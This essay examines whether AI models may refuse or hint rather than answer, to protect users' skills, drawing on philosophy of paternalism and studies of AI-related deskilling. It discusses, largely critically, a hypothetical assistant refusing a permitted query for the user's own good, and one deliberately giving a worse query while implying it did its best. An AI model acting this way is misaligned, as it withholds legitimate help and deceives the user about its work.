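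This is a problem for anyone who defends refusals by saying that users can go elsewhere. If the analyst can easily leave, the refusal needs little justification but probably won't preserve her skill, because she will take the request to a competitor. If she can't leave, the refusal may make her practise, but it is also much closer to the restrictions Mill and Feinberg had in mind.

### One rule for millions of people

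A developer's rule for when its assistant should refuse may apply to millions of strangers, whereas a friend who refuses a favour affects one person he knows. If the rule covered ten million users and was wrong for one in a hundred, the assistant would wrongly refuse 100,000 people. A single refusal is easy to excuse when users can turn to another assistant, but they would lose that option if the few companies that make the leading assistants adopted the same rule.

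A refusal may be less insulting, however, when the same rule applies to many people. Tsai thinks people resent paternalism from friends and relatives mainly because it shows distrust, but object to paternalistic laws mostly because the laws limit what they can do. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a general law has an advantage because it singles nobody out and so carries less risk of stigma. He is answering the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who objects that general policies are disrespectful because they fail to tell individuals apart.

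An assistant could meet Quong's objection by looking at each user's history. It might refuse the analyst because she has requested more than two hundred queries and written none, while answering a colleague who practises every Friday. This would target refusals better, but the analyst would lose the consolation that the rule applies to everyone. She could take the refusal as a comment on her in particular, even though the assistant's policy may affect as many people as a law does.

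Turner also thinks governments keep this advantage only if they show the right attitude towards the people they govern. The same condition applies to companies, whose users can't vote them out.

### Open and concealed withholding

An assistant can withhold an answer openly, by saying that it is giving only a hint so that the analyst gets some practice. Or it can give the hint as though that were all it had. Nudges change how choices are presented to make some of them more likely, and Dworkin distinguishes them by how open they are. Students in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but may not know that somebody put it there to improve their diet. A warning on a cigarette packet has an obvious purpose. A still more open nudge would also explain how it works.

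Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject the influence on learning of it, and it would then stop working. A hint probably limits the analyst's autonomy in this way if the assistant hides that it is holding back, because she would ask for the whole query or go elsewhere if she knew. Concealment therefore takes away her chance to look for a substitute, and that chance was one of the main excuses for refusing her.

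A refusal can be objectionable even when the assistant is open about it. Cornell points out that a cafeteria could put up signs explaining its arrangement of the food and still strike people as paternalistic. But he also compares two ways a husband might get his overworked wife to work less. In the first, he has her inessential meeting rescheduled and nearly drags her off to go sailing, which she loves. In the second, he hides her phone where she is likely to forget it, gets their daughter to call and say she misses her, and sometimes fails to pass on work messages. Cornell thinks the husband behaves worse in the second case, though his wife could resist him more easily. He uses this to argue that coercion isn't what makes paternalism objectionable. The cases also differ in openness, since in the first the wife knows exactly what her husband is doing and can argue with him.

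A measure can still work when people know about it, although those who conceal one might say it would fail. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option was no less effective when people were told it had been chosen because it usually works.

### A worse answer passed off as the best

Concealment becomes deception if the assistant deliberately gives the analyst a poor query and lets her believe that it did its best. Suppose the assistant writes a query that leaves out returned goods, hoping she will spot the mistake and learn from it. It lies if it tells her this is the best it can do, but even handing over the query without comment misleads her, as the husband in one of Dworkin's examples misleads his wife when he replaces his sleeping pills with cough medicine to protect her.

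Dworkin notes that coercion makes an option less attractive, whereas a lie can make a person's aim harder to achieve without her knowing. If the assistant refuses at nine, the analyst has three hours to find another way to produce her noon report, but if it gives her a bad query, she has a wrong figure and no reason to look for another way.

He holds that lying is wrong in itself, even when strong enough reasons outweigh the wrong. Anyone who defends giving the analyst a bad query therefore has to justify deceiving her as well as overriding her. Doctors who prescribe placebos have to justify both too, but their patients may get better. The analyst can't check queries, so she will probably send the wrong figure to her manager.

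A soft paternalist has a further reason to reject this method. Soft paternalism permits stepping in when a person doesn't know what she is doing, as with Feinberg's man who mistakes arsenic for salt. Here the assistant would create that ignorance, because she would send a faulty report believing it was sound.

### What users recognise as interference

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) examines whether people recognise when an AI assistant oversteps. Its field study had 305 participants and covered 23 everyday scenarios in which assistants took more or less initiative on the user's behalf. Participants broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. They did not always see the actions they resisted as reducing their autonomy.

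"Soft paternalism" here seems to mean a mild degree of intervention, not Feinberg's view about choices that aren't voluntary enough, so the result doesn't show public support for his view. The most useful finding is that people can object to an action without feeling less autonomous. A company that asked users only whether they still felt in control could miss much of what they dislike.

The study also concerns assistants that do too much, while the analyst's would do too little. She may feel differently about an assistant that books a flight unasked than about one that won't write a query she requested. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports that 272 people, considering 23 everyday scenarios, most often chose to delegate part of a task. That suggests many people would like to keep some of the work, but the participants themselves decided how much to keep.

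People may also fail to notice a restriction. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment with 137 participants. The paper starts from the concern that opaque systems could restrict people without triggering reactance, the urge to push back when someone limits our freedom. If so, a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that users agree to the restriction.

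None of these studies could show that withholding is justified. If 90% of users were happy for an assistant to refuse them, that would be a good reason to offer them the setting, but it would not mean the analyst had consented. Widespread annoyance would not prove a refusal wrong either, since people can resent a restriction that greatly benefits them.

### What would settle the point

Some of the disagreement is about facts that companies could supply. They know what they promised their customers, and they could record how many people get the answer elsewhere after a refusal, how long it takes them, and how many miss a deadline. They could also say why they withhold answers. Hausman mentions a possible test for mixed motives, whether the policy would still exist if the user's good were the only reason for it. If a company would drop its hints-only rule once it stopped saving money, the rule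 isn't really for the user's good.

An experiment could test whether people mind going without an answer or mind someone else deciding what is good for them. Researchers could give users the same refusal with different explanations, such as high demand or the user's need for practice, and see whether they object more to the second. They could then offer some users an easy way to get the answer anyway, to see whether they still object.

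The moral question would remain. It seems more plausible that Rob owes Fatima a reason for keeping his keys than that he owes her none, though he needs a much weaker reason than the state would need to ban the concert. Someone who thinks he may keep them for any reason he likes, without explanation, should say the same of a free assistant that openly refuses the analyst when she has other ways to get her query.

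## Whether losing a skill is a loss of autonomy

If the assistant owes the analyst a reason for refusing her, protecting her autonomy counts as one only if losing the skill would make her less autonomous. People give up many skills without becoming less free. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining access to GPS. They don't count this as a loss of power over one's life. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values.

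The ability to write database queries is a borderline case. Nobody needs it to decide how to live, but the analyst uses her queries to find out what her company has sold, and if a query is wrong, she will believe something false.

### Competence and authenticity

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue in detail that skill and autonomy are linked. They start from the widely shared idea that autonomy involves self-government, which requires competence and authenticity. Competence consists of the mental capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. A person has authenticity when the values she acts on are her own and don't result from distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

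Most earlier research on AI-assisted decisions considered people's autonomy across their whole lives. Buijsman and colleagues look at single domains, such as medicine or finance. To be autonomous in a domain, a person must be able to tell whether her decisions there are achieving what she wants. This is fairly easy with most tools. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient breathed during a scan. AI systems usually don't show when something is wrong, so the user has to rely on her own knowledge to decide when to trust the output. If long reliance on the system erodes that knowledge, she can no longer tell whether her decisions serve her aims.

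If the analyst's query contains a typing error, the database rejects it and she knows something is wrong. But a query that leaves out returned goods runs normally and gives her a believable number. She might have noticed the omission a year ago.

Buijsman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. A person may become less able to make the judgement herself, or she may lose confidence in judgements she could still make. The second would matter even if the analyst kept her skill, because she might notice an odd figure and still defer to the assistant.

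However, they accept that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer code alone may have no complaint if he and the assistant together produce better code than he once did by himself. They consider losing autonomy in decision-making, or control over one's values, much more serious than losing autonomy in coding or mental arithmetic. The analyst's skill is close to coding, so this concession probably covers her if her figures are now more accurate than they used to be. It doesn't cover her if they are less accurate and she can't tell.

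The argument also concerns one domain at a time. Someone who can't cook has little control over what goes into her dinner, but she may run the rest of her life very well. A defender of withholding has to show that a domain matters to the rest of a person's life before treating a loss in that domain as a loss of the capacity for self-government.

### Abilities that depend on a tool

One objection is that the analyst hasn't lost the ability, because she now exercises it through the assistant. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this kind of view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does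 for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like her, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this claim about beliefs from a less contentious one about mental processing, which would apply to a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. The analyst needs only the second claim, because she wants to count writing queries as one of her abilities.

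Clark and Chalmers answered the objection that someone can take Otto's notebook away. The brain isn't perfectly reliable either, they said, since people sleep, drink and suffer injuries. They thought the notebook was reliable enough if it was generally there when Otto needed it. They described it as a constant in his life, easy to consult, and something he trusts automatically. He had also consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they were unsure whether a belief requires this. The analyst's assistant has the first three features, but she has not accepted tomorrow's query, because she has never seen it.

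Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps to make it part of his mind, but this kind of trust is also what Buijsman and colleagues worry about. Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who had written down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to the wrong street, and they would say that he has a false belief. If the assistant is similarly part of the analyst's mind, its mistakes are her mistakes. The extended mind argument may show that she still has the ability, but it doesn't show that she exercises it well.

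Clark has since applied his view to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical practices that keep delegating thought from degrading a person's own thinking. *Doom Researching* itself distinguishes using AI to convert a unit, or to summarise papers one would otherwise have read, from letting it replace the reflection by which a person directs her own thinking. So even on a view that favours relying on tools, a person has to keep some abilities of her own, though writing queries need not be one of them.

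The extended mind argument also makes withholding help harder to justify. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Hiding Otto's notebook so that he practises remembering would be cruel. The analyst is much better off than Otto because she can learn, and the assistant, unlike his notebook, belongs to a company. But if the assistant has become part of how she thinks, refusing her is worse than declining to drive a friend to a shop.

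### What she gains by not practising

Nobody can keep up every skill, and the analyst could use the hours she saves to learn something she cares about more. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, agree that handing routine work to AI can in principle free people for more creative and strategic work. They also warn that employers may expect more work, faster, until the tool is a practical necessity. If the analyst's manager responds to her speed by doubling the number of reports, she loses the skill without gaining the time. Even then, if the assistant refused her queries, she would still have twice as many reports to write, and less help.

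Choosing not to learn something can be a way of governing oneself, or of exercising what Sneddon calls deep autonomy. But the choice has to be the person's own. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could, in principle, become aware of it. Suppose the analyst used to take pride in working out the figures herself and, after a year of being given finished queries, no longer cares. If a colleague pointed this out, she might say she had better things to be proud of, or she might be dismayed. Either way, she could recognise the change, so the condition is met. Under a stricter test that required her to notice the change as it happened, most adults would be inauthentic, because people's interests often drift without their noticing.

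### Which skills matter

These arguments support different conclusions for different skills. The conclusion depends partly on whether the skill is useful for many choices, whether a person needs it to tell when the AI is wrong, and whether her access to the tool is secure.

Some skills serve almost any plan a person might have. Feinberg used the term "welfare interests" for a person's stake in the basic conditions that nearly everyone needs whatever their goals, such as health, a minimal income and a minimum of intellectual acuity. He contrasted these with particular aims, such as writing a novel or raising a family. Reading and basic reasoning plausibly belong with welfare interests, because someone who loses them can pursue very few plans. Writing queries belongs with particular aims. Since welfare interests require only a minimum of acuity, a person who reasons a little more slowly than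 last year has lost something but can still pursue her goals.

Some of the most widely useful mental abilities may also be the hardest to lose. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people who hand a task over entirely to AI to lose the skill, but think the basic abilities may be more resilient, partly because training rarely improves them much. People who practise a mental exercise tend to get better at that exercise and little else. Abilities that are so hard to improve may be equally hard to weaken, although Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of reliance on AI, or reliance in early childhood, might do. Reading and weighing evidence are learned skills, so this argument doesn't fully apply to them.

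A specialised skill can still matter if a person needs it to catch the AI's mistakes. Denton and colleagues call it ironic that supervising AI well takes expertise that relying on AI may erode. Checking can also be hard enough to discourage people from doing it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites evidence that having to check a lot can make people more likely to accept a machine's errors.

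But checking a piece of work often takes less skill than producing it. A diner can tell that the soup is too salty without being able to make soup. The analyst could compare the assistant's total with the finance department's invoices, or run the query on ten orders she has added up by hand. She might also relearn how to read a query without relearning how to write one. An assistant that warned her when it was likely to be wrong would also help.

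The remaining question is how secure the analyst's access to her assistant is. Otto owns his notebook, but the analyst's provider could raise the price of her assistant or withdraw it. A second assistant or a model on her own computer would reduce that risk. The less secure her access, the more reason she has to keep the skill in case she loses the assistant. An assistant that sometimes refuses her for her own good also makes her access less secure, which increases the risk it gives as a reason for refusing.

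| | Long division | The analyst's queries | Judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve many choices? | Very few | Few outside her job | Nearly all |
| Does she need it to catch the tool's errors? | Rarely, since a rough estimate reveals most slips | Partly, since she can test some results in other ways | Yes, on almost any subject |
| Is access to the tool secure? | Yes, because calculators are cheap and she can own one | Fairly, but the provider or her employer could end it | Not secure enough to rely on, since she must also judge whether to trust the tool |

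Losing the ability to do long division is clearly not a loss of autonomy. *Brainrot* (2026), which is mostly about the dangers of relying on AI, says that calculators do little or no harm to the cognitive abilities of adults who already know the operations. But losing the ability to judge evidence is a loss of autonomy. If the analyst couldn't tell a good reason from a bad one, a second assistant would be of limited use, because she would have to decide which to believe whenever the two disagreed.

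Her ability to write queries falls in between. Losing it has reduced her control over one part of her job, mostly because she can't check the results, but has left the rest of her life much as it was. A gradual decline in her ability to judge evidence would be serious, and a defender of withholding might call that the real danger. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the studies linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking at a single point in time don't establish that anyone's skill declined. Refusing to write her queries would also be an odd remedy, because someone can write queries well and still judge evidence badly.

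### Delegating a judgement about how to live

So far the analyst has delegated a task. Some queries are better than others for finding last month's sales, and which are better doesn't depend on her values. Suppose she instead asks the assistant whether to leave her husband. A friend might predict better than she can how happy she would be, but the decision would still need to reflect what she cares about. If she simply does what the assistant says, she gives up some of her autonomy, no matter how well she writes queries.

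A person can ask for advice and still make the decision herself. Some requests that look like tasks contain a judgement of this kind. For example, a message ending an engagement expresses what the sender thinks she owes the other person. One way to identify such requests is to ask whether it matters that the person makes the choice herself, even if someone else could choose better, which is true of the message but hardly of the query.

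*Who's in Charge?* is about this second kind of delegation. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for these harms. One model screened out conversations that were barely relevant, and a second rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a set of conversations that people also rated.

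Anthropic reports that severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%, compared with less than 1% in software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that people had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates probably underestimate the harm, since people don't always return to the chat to say they regret something.

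In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The share was below average when users showed signs of having made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to them, but it was still above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

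People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. But the result is still a good reason not to treat approval in the moment as proof that an assistant is serving someone's autonomy. It doesn't show that the analyst is wrong to like getting her queries.

The study did not measure skill loss. It looked at each conversation separately and never tested what anyone could do without Claude. The screening step removed purely technical uses, so it would probably have discarded nearly all of the analyst's requests. The closest measure was reliance, which was rated severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. That rating depended on what people wrote, such as that they couldn't get through the day without the AI, and someone can lose a skill without mentioning it. Liu and colleagues class the study with research on agency in personal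 relationships, not with research on whether AI erodes thinking.

The findings do support some restraint. When someone asks whether to leave her husband, an assistant that asks what she wants from the marriage may serve her autonomy better than one that gives a verdict. In a further test with invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues counted refusing, asking for consent and directing the user back to her own values as ways to avoid disempowering her. But they warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's "risks disempowering" her, even with good intentions. An assistant that refuses the analyst's query because it thinks she ought to value the skill would be making that substitution.

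### Evidence that would decide the question

Researchers would need to follow people for years and measure more than how well they do the task without the assistant. They could randomly assign some analysts to get finished queries and others to write their own, then insert errors into the assistant's work and record who notices them. Participants should be free to check the figures however they like, because someone who catches a mistake by looking at the invoices has kept the ability that matters. The researchers should also compare each analyst's accuracy with the assistant to her accuracy before she had it, since Buijsman and colleagues' concession depends on that comparison.

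A separate test could ask both groups to judge evidence about something unrelated, such as a medical claim. If the group given finished queries did worse, the harm would have spread beyond the job, and the appeal to self-government would be much stronger. If that group was worse only at writing queries, the analyst would have lost little more than a job skill. Cash and colleagues list as open questions what effects years of reliance have and whether those effects differ by age and by how well someone had learned the skill.

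The researchers could also study what happens when access ends. Losing the skill would have reduced analysts' freedom only a little if those without it found another tool within a day, but a lot if they lost jobs or had to accept worse ones. Interviews, which Sharma and colleagues also recommend, could show whether people had known what they were giving up and were content with the exchange.

Even complete data wouldn't settle whether the analyst's loss of skill is a loss of autonomy. Some people think that understanding one's own work is part of governing one's own life, so they would say she has lost autonomy even if every figure were right and her access to the assistant were guaranteed. Others would say only that her job has changed, though her title hasn't. If she holds the first view, she has a reason to practise, but if only the assistant's designers hold it, they would be refusing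 her request for the sake of an ideal she doesn't share.

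## How much skill people lose when AI gives them answers

Dworkin's insurance argument requires the loss of a skill to be far-reaching, which depends partly on how much of the skill people lose. The hypothetical analyst loses all of hers, but researchers who measured the effect of AI on real pupils, programmers, doctors and paid volunteers found much smaller losses. There is fairly strong evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers, but the evidence that adults lose skills they already have is weak and conflicting. Nobody seems to have followed informed adults for several years.

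### Failing to learn, losing a skill and trying less hard

Discussions of AI and "deskilling" often merge three effects. A new graduate who joins the analyst's team and gets finished queries from his first day may never learn to write them. The analyst, who used to write her own, may lose the ability because she no longer practises, which is skill decay. A third colleague can still write queries as well as ever but gives up on a difficult one after two minutes because he has got used to instant answers.

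Only the analyst has lost an ability she once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "deskilling" for cases like hers, in which decisions to delegate, each perhaps reasonable, together erode a skill. It describes this as the most visible kind of failure, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline shows only if someone keeps assessing them, and nobody has tested the analyst since she began using the assistant.

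The difference matters because the argument from future autonomy fits the analyst best. Refusing the graduate would give him a new ability, which is closer to educating him than to protecting a freedom he already has. The third colleague may start trying again once the result matters. So evidence about either man is a poor substitute for evidence about the analyst.

### Giving up sooner after a few minutes of help

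Liu and colleagues ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people in total, in sessions of about a quarter of an hour. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first twelve, about half of them had an assistant that already held the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

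Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would probably be dropped from the control group, but could stay in the AI group by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check left 185 of the 191 people in the AI group, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group.

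The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this problem by testing everyone on easy fractions before anyone had help. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. Each person faced three final problems, so the AI group had one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

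The third experiment found the effect in reading as well as arithmetic. In it, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One group had the assistant for the first five questions, the control group did not, and both did the last three alone. On those three, the group that had used the assistant got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

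In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers directly did worst. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they hadn't used the assistant. Liu and colleagues don't treat this comparison as causal, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The groups had similar scores at the start, but those scores came from only three easy problems. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might have copied the answers and also rushed the final problems.

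Some of the gap between the groups may be learning that the AI group missed, because the control group had just practised on eleven or twelve problems and seen the solution after every mistake. The skipping suggests that the AI group also tried less hard. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. They add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Skill decay is an unlikely explanation, because a quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget fractions.

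A lasting loss of persistence would affect more of a person's life than the loss of any single skill, since almost every plan requires sticking at something difficult. But Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount whatever they answered, and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Skipping a fraction problem under those conditions is weak evidence that someone would give up on work her job depended on. The researchers also tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

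### Learning less from finished answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions. The pupils' results counted towards their grades, which gave them more reason to try. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Some classes practised with textbooks alone, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others with a guided tutor that had the teachers' solutions but gave hints instead of answers.

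Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with textbooks alone. On the exam, the textbook group averaged about 32 marks out of 100, and the chatbot group scored 17% lower, a difference of about five marks. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. The tutor's hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the group's gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

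*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, looks at why the chatbot did harm. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it that question. But the researchers think pupils' reliance on the chatbot instead of working through the material is a more likely cause of the harm than its mistakes. Pupils who used the chatbot didn't believe they had learned less, and the tutor group wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

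Adults may misjudge themselves in a similar way. The economist David Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). If people can't tell how much they have learned, asking the analyst whether she feels less able would reveal little.

The Turkish exams came straight after practice, so they don't show what pupils knew a month later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, using millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study is observational and relies on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to AI and whether anyone was supervising them. It also concerns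 people who are still learning, like the analyst's new graduate.

Experienced workers can also learn less when they have AI help. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The group that had the assistant for the tasks averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference may have been due to chance.

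More than half of these programmers had been coding for at least seven years. Those who worked without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill the analyst most needs to check her figures. But the quiz covered a library that was new to everyone, so it couldn't show whether anyone had become worse at programming they already knew.

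The size of the gap is also uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups, where d is the difference divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). With 26 people per group, Shen and Tamkin had that chance only if d was at least nearly 0.8, which is large. They found a d of 0.74. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true gap may well be less than 17 points.

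As in the fractions experiment, the results varied with how people used the assistant. The four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. The groups were small and people chose how to work, so this is at most a hint that finished code does less harm to someone who studies it.

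In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Other online experiments that rely on people to work unaided, including Liu and colleagues', may have a similar problem.

Failing to learn doesn't always leave people worse off. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave business consultants ChatGPT, and training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants outscored colleagues without ChatGPT on all three tasks, but there was no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better on their own afterwards. They ended up with roughly the technical knowledge they started with, but had done work that would otherwise have been beyond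 them. The working paper covers 573 consultants, while Neely (2026), in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, gives 487 for the version in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

### Whether experienced doctors get worse

Direct evidence that experts lose skills is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested for this directly. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

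In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed every adenoma in six more patients per hundred.

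The fall may have had another cause. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that had changed.

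*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, and says this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the relative fall in the main measure. The study was probably too small to tell whether that drop was due to chance. A better reason to doubt a loss of skill is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

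Even if the software did cause the fall, this study, the best-known evidence of deskilling, may show that the doctors tried less hard rather than that they lost skill. They had practised for decades and still worked without the software on some days, so they probably didn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it.

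The doctors may not have done better with the software either. When it was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below their earlier rate, though the difference could be chance. Buijsman and colleagues think losing an ability may be harmless if the person and the tool do better work together, but that condition may not be met here. The patients are the ones at risk, however, so a hospital that limited the software to protect them would not be acting paternalistically.

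A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma). The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but their before and after rates were about the same once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

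Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also had no comparison group that never used the software, and the less experienced doctors may have been improving anyway, which could hide a decline. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, which found that detection rates without AI held up after the software arrived.

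### People who kept what they gained

Some workers seem to have improved by using AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer service staff whose software suggested replies to customers. They resolved 15% more issues on average with the software, and kept some of their gains when it was unavailable. Tsipursky writes in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026) that the study suggested inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with the software's help.

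These employees saw the suggestions while dealing with real customers and could see how people responded, whereas the Turkish pupils could copy an answer without following the method. The analyst could be in either position. If she read each query before running it, a year of good examples might even have improved the queries she writes herself, but her routine doesn't require her to read them.

AI can also teach people. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. In *Is AI making us dumber?*, a *Science News* overview, Rosen (2026) writes that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, but that tools that guide people may help them keep their skills.

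### What this implies for an informed adult over years

The analyst differs from the people in these studies in how long she has used AI and in what she could do beforehand.

| Study | Did people have the skill already? | How long did they use AI? | When did they work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Partly, since teachers had covered the topics | Part of each of four sessions | Later in the same session |
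| Shen and Tamkin | No, the library was new to them | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | About three months | On other days in the same months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes, though some were still fairly new | About 100 examinations or more, for most doctors | After the software had gone |
| The analyst (hypothetical) | Yes | A year of working days | Never |

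None of these studies found a loss nearly as complete as hers. In Poland, the doctors' detection rate fell to about four-fifths of what it had been, and AI may not have caused all of the fall. Anyone who defends withholding answers therefore has to argue that small effects build up over time. Liu and colleagues think they might, because each quick answer makes unaided work feel harder and the next request more tempting.

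The losses from each session with an assistant can't just add up. If every session lowered a person's score by another six percentage points, the drop in the second fractions experiment, someone who started at 77% would be unable to solve anything after thirteen sessions, and that doesn't happen to people who use AI every day. The effect might grow slowly, or level off once people are used to quick answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer interventions. This is slightly reassuring, but a university course is short compared with a career.

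The studies could also understate the problem. Most used chatbots or software that marks images, whereas newer assistants can carry out long tasks with little user involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from assistants that don't require them to think about what to ask.

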